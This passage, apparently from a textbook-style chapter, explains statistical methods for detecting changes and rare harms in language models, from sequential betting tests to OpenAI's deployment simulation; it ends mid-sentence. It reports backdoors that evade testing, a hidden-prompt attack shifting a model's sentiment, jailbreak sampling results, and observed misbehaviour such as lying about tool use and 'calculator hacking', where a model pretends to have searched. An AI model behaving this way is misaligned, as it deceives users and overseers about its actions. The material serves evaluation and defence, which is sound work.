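A developer who updates a model every week wants to avoid fixing the sample size in advance and accumulating false alarms. Richter and colleagues avoid both with a *sequential test*, which the tester can stop at any time. Running the test is like placing bets that the model has changed.

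1. Choose a behaviour score between 0 and 1, such as toxicity, and give the gambler a starting wealth of $W_0 = 1$.
2. Give the next prompt to both models and score the answers. Call the old model's score $b_t$ and the new model's $b'_t$.
3. Update the wealth:
$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$
Here $\phi$ is the betting rule, a small neural network trained only on earlier prompts, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, which is 0 if no change is acceptable.
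4. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, stop and report a change. For a false-positive rate of $\alpha = 0.05$, that means a wealth of 20.
5. Otherwise, retrain the betting rule with the new scores included and return to step 2.

If the models are the same, each bet is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the gambler's wealth has at most a one-in-20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. The tester can therefore look at the result after every prompt and stop at any time without raising the false-positive rate.

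Suppose the betting rule multiplies the wealth by 1.4 when only the new model's answer is toxic, by 0.6 when only the old model's is, and by 1 otherwise. If only the new model is toxic on 20% of prompts and only the old model on 5%, the wealth grows by about 4% per prompt and reaches 20 after roughly 70 prompts. If the two rates are both 5%, the wealth tends to shrink. In practice, the test takes longer because the network has to learn a good bet first.

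The tolerance $\varepsilon$ makes the gambler pay a small fee on every prompt, so a minor change never becomes profitable. It corresponds to a distance between the two score distributions, defined as the largest difference in the average of $\phi$ that any allowed betting rule could find. Richter and colleagues suggest setting $\varepsilon$ to the size of a change the tester already accepts. For example, altering the sampling settings of Llama 3 8B moved its toxicity scores by 0.0038, so an auditor who accepts that much variation can set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0038.

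The method was tested without a tolerance on three small models that were fine-tuned to undo their safety training, with ten versions of each saved along the way. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected the least-changed versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and detected the more altered ones much sooner. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models over up to 4,000 prompts.

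Those results depend on a good scorer. The researchers note that for behaviours such as deception, nobody may yet know how to compute a reliable score from a prompt and its answer. They also say that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as a *backdoor*, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. If no prompt in the stream contains the trigger, the scores stay the same and the test cannot detect the backdoor.

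### Changing the prompt instead of the model

The same statistics can show whether a detail of the prompt affects one model's answers. Rauba and colleagues sample $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the altered one. They compute the cosine similarity between each pair of answers to the original prompt, and between each of those answers and each answer to the altered prompt. If the alteration has no effect, the two sets of similarities should have similar distributions. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these distributions, and a permutation test gives the p-value. The permutation test has to shuffle whole answers rather than individual similarities, because similarities that share an answer are not independent.

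In one experiment, models answered a health question in an assigned role. GPT-4's answers did not change significantly when it played any of four medical roles, but they did when it played a comedian or a reviewer for an AI conference. Its effect sizes for the medical roles were still between 0.20 and 0.25 because the divergence is biased upwards in small samples, so an effect size of 0.2 here does not mean that the answers changed. For Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, three medical roles had a significant effect and none of the other roles did, which is the reverse of what one would expect.

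The test can miss unfair differences in how a model treats two groups. Suppose a model approves half of the loan applications from men and rejects every identical application from women, and two answers count as similar if they give the same decision. Two answers to men then agree half the time, and so do an answer to a man and an answer to a woman, so the test finds no difference when it starts from the men's prompt. It does find one when it starts from the women's prompt, because two answers to women always agree. Testers can detect such differences by running the test in both directions or by using MMD, which includes the similarities within both groups.

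### Requests that differ only in the user's group

Unequal treatment is often invisible in any single answer. A model might suggest engineering to 30% of the young men who ask for career advice and 20% of the young women with the same grades and interests. A judge who read the answers one at a time would pass them all, because each is reasonable on its own. Detecting the gap with 80% power requires comparing about 300 answers for each group.

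Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, ran comparisons of this kind on nine models. They wrote prompts for 70 realistic situations, such as asking for advice or for a description of someone's approach to teamwork, and varied only the person's name or age. A language model split each answer into claims and checked whether another answer supported them. The similarity of two answers was the share of claims in each that the other supported. If answers from different groups are less similar than answers within a group, the tested model treats the groups differently.

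| Model | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 26% | 13% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13% | 5% | 10% |

The table gives the share of prompts on which four of the models showed a statistically significant difference. At a 5% significance level, about 5% of prompts should show one by chance, so the figure for Claude 3 Sonnet and gender is no evidence of bias. The other figures are also approximate, because Xu and colleagues use a t-test that treats the similarities as independent, which they aren't. A permutation test would be safer. All of these models are old by now, and newer ones may differ.

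Standard scorers were little help. In a test on artificial answers, where the researchers knew which sets came from different kinds of people, their method classified 70% of comparisons correctly. A toxicity scorer classified 51% correctly, because hardly any of the answers were offensive and nearly all scored zero.

The test detects both justified and unjustified differences between groups, so a significant difference still needs interpretation. A model has a good reason to discuss pensions with a 60-year-old and entry-level jobs with a 20-year-old, but not to describe an applicant with a typically Black name as less cooperative.

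### From "different" to a description of the difference

A two-sample test can show that two models behave differently, but not which one is better. When Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with Aya 23, a model built for many languages, the test detected a difference in translation quality after about 100 prompts in nearly every run. The change from Llama to Aya was an improvement, with the average score rising from 0.168 to 0.297.

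The size of a difference is also a weak guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found a moderate correlation ($R^2$ of 0.39) between the MMD between versions of a model and the difference in their accuracy on a coding test. In some cases the MMD was large even though both versions failed nearly every problem, because one wrote plausible but incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish.

The tester could read the answers to find out what changed, but people easily see spurious patterns in a few dozen texts. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate the reading and then test the conclusions. Their method has four steps.

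1. Group the prompts by topic, collect answers from both models, and set some of the prompts aside.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group and ask it to describe how the two models differ. This description is the hypothesis.
3. Give the hypothesis to another language model, together with a single answer to one of the prompts set aside. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it scores how well the answer fits the description of each. Repeat this for many answers.
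4. Accept the hypothesis if the scores separate the two models better than chance would. A correction for multiple tests keeps the expected share of false hypotheses among the accepted ones at 5% or less.

The strength of an accepted hypothesis is its *AUC*, the probability that the scores correctly rank two random answers, one from each model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Generating and testing a hypothesis costs about nine cents.

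To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the persona correctly, even though the prompts were about other traits.

They then applied it to a Llama 3 8B model with ten facts edited directly in its parameters. The edited model's scores barely changed on a set of yes-or-no questions about personality and values. On free-text answers to the same material, an average of 41 out of 135 hypotheses were accepted. The edited model tended to digress into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. It also seemed more willing to justify harm or deception.

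That last finding is less certain than it sounds, because it comes from a summary that a language model wrote after reading all the accepted hypotheses, and the researchers did not test the summary's themes separately. The average AUC was also only 0.63 on these prompts, so the difference between typical answers was small. An accepted hypothesis may also contain false clauses if the rest of it helps to distinguish the models. The finding is still a good reason to write a targeted safety test for the edited model. A pass/fail test would work well, since the tester now knows what to look for.

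As with any other test, the results depend on the choice of prompts. Pope and colleagues also examined a model whose developers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter. Prompts about personality produced no accepted hypotheses, while prompts that asked the model to complete sentences about people and other subjects produced ten on average. The model had become vaguer and made more factual mistakes. The researchers add that their method examines typical answers and may miss rare failures.

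### Changes that leave every score the same

The usual way to check an updated model is to rerun a pass/fail test suite, and few methods are better for a known harm. The results show whether the model got better or worse, and harmless variation in its answers does not obscure them. But a suite reduces thousands of answers to a few rates, and many changes in behaviour do not affect those rates.

| Change after an update | Why the scores stay the same | What could detect it |
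|---|---|---|
| Harm scores drift from 0 to 0.5 | The cut-off for failure is 0.75 | A sequential test on the scores |
| Failures move from questions about drugs to questions about weapons | The overall failure rate is unchanged | A comparison prompt by prompt |
| Men and women get different career advice | Every answer is acceptable | A group-swap comparison |
| The model always takes the same side of a political question | Either side is acceptable | A comparison of the views expressed |
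| A trigger phrase unlocks harmful answers | No prompt contains the phrase | Nothing, until someone tries the phrase |

An attacker could exploit the same gap. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, describe an attack that hides text in a model's prompt to shift the overall sentiment of its answers, while each answer looks unaltered. A company might do this to make a shopping assistant slightly less positive about a rival's products. The researchers propose measuring simple features of many answers, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and comparing the distributions with a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative curves. With 20 features, the tester should divide the significance threshold by 20, because otherwise one of them will probably raise a false alarm eventually.

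Benchmark scores and trained classifiers can both miss a change in a model. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, quantizing Llama 3 70B to 8 bits lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 78.2% to 77.8%. Classifiers they trained to tell the quantized model's answers from the original's were right about half the time, the same as guessing. An auditor who saw only ordinary answers would probably conclude that the model was unchanged. That would be close enough for most purposes, but neither result rules out a difference on the few prompts where a small shift in probabilities decides whether the model refuses.

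## Rare harmful answers

If a new model's output distribution is close to a safe model's, its rate of harmful answers can be only slightly higher. This limit is useful for common harms, but a slight increase in the rate of a rare harm can make it many times more frequent. Pass/fail tests measure harm directly, but they also miss rare harms when they sample only a few answers per request.

### What a small distance guarantees

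Let $r_P$ and $r_Q$ be the probabilities that the old model and the new one give a harmful answer. Giving a harmful answer is a single event, so, as in the comparison with human answers, the two rates can differ by no more than the total variation:

$$|r_Q - r_P| \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

In the drug example, Q2, the candidate with more dangerous doses, reaches this limit exactly. Its total variation is 0.01, and harm rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

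KL divergence gives a similar limit. Suppose a tester sorts all answers into two clusters, harmful and harmless. Clustering can only lower a KL divergence, so

$$r_Q \log \frac{r_Q}{r_P} + (1 - r_Q) \log \frac{1 - r_Q}{1 - r_P} \le \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P).$$

Q2's KL divergence from the old model is 0.017 nats. With $r_P = 0.001$, the inequality limits $r_Q$ to about 1.1%, so Q2 is close to the worst case here too. The better-known *Pinsker's inequality*, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, is much looser and limits $r_Q$ only to 9.3%.

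The rarer the harm, the larger the relative increase that the same divergence allows:

| Old model's harm rate | Highest new rate at 0.017 nats | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 1.6 times |
| 1% | 3.3% | 3.3 times |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 11 times |
| One in a million | 0.25% | 2,500 times |

To be sure that a rare harm has at most doubled, a tester needs a KL divergence below about 0.39 times the old harm rate. For a rate of 0.1%, that is 0.0004 nats. But even with only four outcome types, two sets of 5,000 answers from the same model differ by an average of 0.0006 nats. A distance between whole distributions therefore gives little information about events that are rarer than the distance itself.

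These limits also require measuring distance between the answers themselves, or between categories that keep harmful answers separate, so they may not hold for distances between embeddings. A transport distance that places harmful answers far from harmless ones gives a tighter limit, but only if the tester can already recognize the harmful answers.

### One answer against 10,000

Angell and colleagues showed how much harm a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any *jailbreak* (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). For each request, they compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

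| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more requests.

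The last column does not show how often a user would receive a harmful answer. A request that produces harm once in 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of being counted there, and one that produces it half the time is practically certain to be counted, but each adds just one to the total. Telling them apart requires the query risk of each request. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's output distribution for request $x$, and $h(y)$ is 1 when the judge calls answer $y$ harmful and 0 otherwise, the query risk is

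$$r = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, h(y).$$

### Why three or five answers are too few

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, sampled one to five answers per prompt from four small models. More answers revealed more harmful behaviour, but each extra answer revealed less than the one before. They conclude that about three answers per prompt are enough to reveal most of the vulnerability that a tester can observe.

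Diminishing returns don't support that conclusion, because they occur whatever the query risks are. If prompt $i$ has query risk $r_i$, going from $k$ answers per prompt to $k+1$ adds on average

$$\sum_i r_i (1 - r_i)^k$$

newly detected prompts, and this number always falls as $k$ grows. Suppose that 10 prompts have a query risk of 0.5 and 90 have a query risk of 0.001. Three answers each would expose about 9 of the 100 prompts and five would expose about 10, so the curve would look nearly flat. With 10,000 answers each, practically all 100 would fail.

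In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers was almost the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share was 0.63% both times, while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. For both models, five answers per prompt estimated the average rate of unsafe answers accurately but missed at least half of the failing prompts.

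A tester who cannot collect 150 answers for every prompt can start with the prompts most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-answer results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the failures found in the longer run, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. With either method, about three quarters of these failures were outside the top tenth, so a low rank does not show that a prompt is safe.

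Lowering the temperature does not remove the problem. The Broadwaters' models ran at a temperature of only 0.2, and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful answers at every temperature tested.

### What a clean result proves

A test with no failures still allows for some harm, and the amount is easy to calculate. If a model gives harmful answers at rate $r$, the chance that $n$ independent answers are all harmless is $(1-r)^n$. This chance is 5% when

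$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of $n$ answers is harmful, we can be 95% confident only that the harm rate is below about $3/n$. Medical researchers call this the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use for complications that have not yet occurred in any patient.

Suppose a developer samples 10,000 answers to requests typical of its users and finds nothing harmful. The true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.03%, which is 300 a day if users send a million requests a day. To lower that upper limit to one a day, the developer would have to sample three million answers and find nothing harmful.

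Public benchmarks are far smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that finding no harmful answers on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, is consistent with a harmful-answer rate of up to 0.57%. A model with a rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on 313 prompts 73% of the time.

Kaur also defends benchmarks as a test for common harms. With 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 0.5% is about 14 times as likely to get a clean result as one with a rate of 1%, so a clean result is good evidence for the lower rate. But a model with a rate of 0.05% is only 1.3 times as likely to get one as a model with a rate of 0.1%, so here a clean result is hardly any evidence for the lower rate.

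The $3/n$ limit applies only to the kind of request that the tester sampled. For example, 10,000 clean answers to one request limit that request's query risk but not the risk of other requests. The limit also holds only if the judge catches every failure. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their judge with human labels on 200 answers and found that it caught 76% of the failures. At that catch rate, the limit rises to about $3.9/n$.

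If a developer reports "0%" without giving the number of answers, readers can't calculate an upper limit on the true rate of harmful answers, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out. If the developer doesn't say how it rounded the figure, readers also can't be sure that the count was zero.

For agents, the meaning of a clean result also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with $k$ steps, each of which succeeds with a small probability $p$. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within $B$ step attempts is about $Bp^k$. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about $(Bp)^k/k!$. With four steps, $p = 0.001$ and 100 step attempts, the chance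 is about one in ten billion if the agent starts over after each failure and about four in a million if it keeps its progress.

Suppose a tester tries each of the four steps ten times and the agent always fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate with 97.5% confidence that, if failures erase all progress, the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, that limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at any step in deployment than it was in the test, which the test results cannot confirm.

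### Estimating query risk with fewer samples

Plain sampling requires many answers to measure a small query risk. If the risk is one in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers will contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed with *importance sampling*. They draw answers from a less safe variant of the model, in which harmful answers are more common, and then correct for the difference.

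Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the variant's output distribution. From $k$ of its answers, the estimated query risk of the original model is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i).$$

Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model is to produce it, compared with the variant. The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that it is right on average. To see why, take the average over answers from $q$:

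$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\, \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, h(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, h(y) = r.$$

The variant's probabilities cancel, provided that it can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose the original model's query risk is 0.0001 and every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the variant. About 50 of 500 answers from the variant will be harmful, and each gets a weight of 0.001. The estimated risk is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 13% of that value. Sampling from the original model would require more than 500,000 answers for the same precision.

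The real saving is much smaller because the weights vary. Each answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so a few answers can have far larger weights than the rest. Angell and colleagues report that their method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked on harmless questions, where they estimated how often models made up facts or told users what they wanted to hear. Its advantage was greatest for the rarer behaviours.

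The evidence is weaker for the smallest risks. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests where none of those samples was harmful. When ten of the plain samples were harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true risk ran from 0.05% to 0.18%. An unbiased estimate can also be too low most of the time. If the variant rarely gives one kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, most estimates will miss it and be too low, while an occasional one will be far too high.

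The method requires access to the model's parameters, so a developer can use it on its own models but an outside auditor of a closed model can't.

### More samples, more mistakes by the judge

Repeated sampling gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests with only harmless answers will be flagged at least once in 10,000 answers. The judge must have made fewer such mistakes on Olmo-3-7B's answers, since only 17.9% of its requests were flagged at all. The rate was at most about one in 50,000 if the mistakes fell evenly across requests. Mistakes may have been more common on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, so some of the 74.0% of its requests that were flagged could be false alarms.

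The judge that Angell and colleagues used, a model trained for StrongREJECT, may flag many harmless answers as harmful. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that this judge had flagged, and found only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but it also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common, which fits the counts.) Many of these answers came from deliberate attacks, which can produce strange text that is hard to judge, so the judge may do better on answers to plain requests.

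False alarms are especially damaging in importance sampling. A harmless refusal may be about as likely under the original model as under the variant, so its weight can be near 1. In a sample of 500, one wrongly flagged refusal with that weight adds 0.002 to the estimate, 20 times the true risk in the example above.

Replacing the judge can change the result substantially. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests from Llama 2 7B, an older model. Under a rule that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, the model failed on all 50 requests. When a Qwen3 model judged how specific and convincing the answers were, it failed on half. Some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

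A tester can correct for a judge's errors by measuring them on answers that people have labelled. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use such labels to estimate how often the judge catches failures and how often it raises false alarms. They then set a stricter pass mark that allows for the uncertainty in both estimates. This lets a tester combine a small human-labelled sample with a much larger one labelled by the judge.

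The correction helps little with very rare harms. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and the tester wants to show that the harm rate is below 0.1%. The judge would flag 2.00% of a perfectly safe model's answers and 2.09% of the answers from a model with a 0.1% harm rate. By Feng and colleagues' formula, the tester would need nearly 70,000 human-labelled answers to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough to give the safe model even a 50% chance of passing. People could establish the same limit by reading 3,000 of the model's answers directly and finding none harmful.

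For rare harms, it is therefore better to use the judge as a filter and have people read everything it flags. Their review removes the false alarms, but it does not find the harmful answers that the judge misses.

### Rewording and unseen requests

Query risk applies to one exact wording, and rephrasing the request can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, none designed to get around the tested models' safety training. The estimated risk often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's risk rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase.

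The pattern held in fresh samples for a subset of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 to 11% of the original requests, but to 61% of the worst paraphrases. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. Measuring the risk of only one wording, however precisely, can badly underestimate the risk of the request.

With risks for many requests, a tester can estimate how bad the worst of a new set will be. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of requests whose query risk is at most $\tau$. The probability that at least one of $n$ new requests of the same kind exceeds $\tau$ is

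$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If one request in 1,000 has a risk above 50%, for example, a batch of 1,000 new requests has a 63% chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the 70% was probably a rewording of one in the 30%. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be harder.

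The formula can't predict risks higher than any in the tester's sample, because there $F(\tau)$ is estimated as 1. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the sample. Let $p_n$ be the query risk that only one request in $n$ exceeds. They assume that for large $n$

$$-\log p_n = C\, n^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest risks in the sample. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then shrinks $-\log p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose that one request in 100 has a risk above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk above one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more such steps bring it to 4.1, so about one request in 100,000 should have a risk above 1.7%, although no request in a sample of 1,000 may have come close to that.

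Jones and colleagues tested this on model-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Some misses were large, and the average error was a factor of about 50.

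Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could provide better risk estimates for such forecasts.

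The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the sample, but a popular chatbot answers billions a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the sample and the later requests from the same source. But real users may ask about things no tester thought of, and people who want harmful answers can change their requests when the model refuses.

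## Forecasting misbehaviour rates from real conversations

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can use records of what users asked its last model to estimate what they will ask the next one. OpenAI uses these records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Most safety tests cannot measure that rate, even with a perfect judge and unlimited samples, because it depends on how often users make each kind of request.

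### Why curated prompts give the wrong rate

If prompt $x$ makes up a share $w(x)$ of all prompts and has query risk $r_x$, the overall failure rate is

$$\sum_x w(x)\, r_x.$$

The model determines the query risks, but the tester chooses the shares in a test, and after release they depend on what users ask. Testers usually pick prompts that are likely to cause failures, so test failure rates are much higher than those in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of a set of difficult prompts about hate, while a judge flagged only 0.039% of its answers in ordinary ChatGPT conversations as hateful.

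Testing on curated prompts can misrank models as well as misestimate their failure rates. Suppose one request in 1,000 is difficult. The old model fails on 10% of difficult requests and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and the new model fails on 5% and 0.03%. A test made only of difficult requests would show the failure rate halving, even though the rate across all user requests rises from about 20 to 35 per 100,000.

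Similarly, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. OpenAI builds these prompt sets, which it calls Challenging Prompts, from real messages on which earlier models failed, so a new model can look better on them just because it fails on different messages.

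### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps.

1. *Sample.* Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. *Regenerate.* Have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
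3. *Audit.* Run an automated search through the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. *Forecast.* Fix a judge's instructions for each category of misbehaviour, including any that the audit has added. The share of new answers that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. *Check.* After release, apply the same judges to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

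In the formula above, $x$ is now a whole conversation up to the user's latest message. The forecast combines the new model's query risks with the shares from the old model's conversations, while the real rate depends on the shares after release. The simulation stops after one answer per conversation, which is enough to estimate an average rate. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

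The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The study excluded conversations with attached files and those from business customers, users who do not let OpenAI train on their data, and other companies' software that calls the models, so the rates may differ in those cases.

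GPT-5 Thinking judged the answers in 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's emotional dependence, and nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers made the forecasts for earlier releases in retrospect, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. They registered their first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so hindsight could not have influenced the new forecasts, although they were not pre-release predictions.

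### Did the rates go up or down?

Nine of the categories have Challenging Prompts, and the four releases give three updates, so the two methods can be compared in 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were ties. No model failed on any prompt about extremism, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Counting a tie as half right would raise the method's accuracy from 54% to 65%, which still leaves a clear gap. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, both little better than guessing.

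A developer cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it would be more useful to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. In the published figures, the simulated rate changed by at least that factor in 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of those 12. These results are useful, but the sample is small.

### How close were the forecasts?

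OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a forecast that every rate will stay the same, which needs no simulation. Some misbehaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so even a crude forecast correlates strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

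The registered test reached the same verdict. If a forecast gives a category the rate $p$, and the judge flags $K$ of $N$ real answers, the forecast's penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right],$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals the observed rate. Simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher than that of assuming no change. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gives no evidence of an overall gain.

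| Flagged answers per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few common misbehaviours dominate the average. Simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but it also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, when they became more common. With fabricated facts excluded, simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast on average.

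Williams and colleagues stress that simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. Splitting the categories this way favours simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in every category chosen for changing that much. The result does support the more modest claim that simulation can sometimes warn of a problem, which a no-change forecast can never do.

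Simulation did better than the rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, with a lower penalty in 6 of 9 categories and a p-value of 0.047. The researchers do not count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts made before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

### The miss on calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the behaviour to nearly disappear, but its rate tripled.

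Finding calculator hacking is also the method's best success. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that release, the audit found it without anyone having to write a test for it first. The researchers know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations over the whole period.

The audit found no new misalignment in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out any new misalignment more common than about 0.003%, assuming the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The audit's one success, in detecting a fairly common behaviour, is weak evidence for that assumption.

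### Errors from the environment and errors from the prompts

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because users' conversations change. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, collected after the release. Writing $s_{5.4}$ for that simulated rate, $s_{5.2}$ for the original forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r$ for the real rate,

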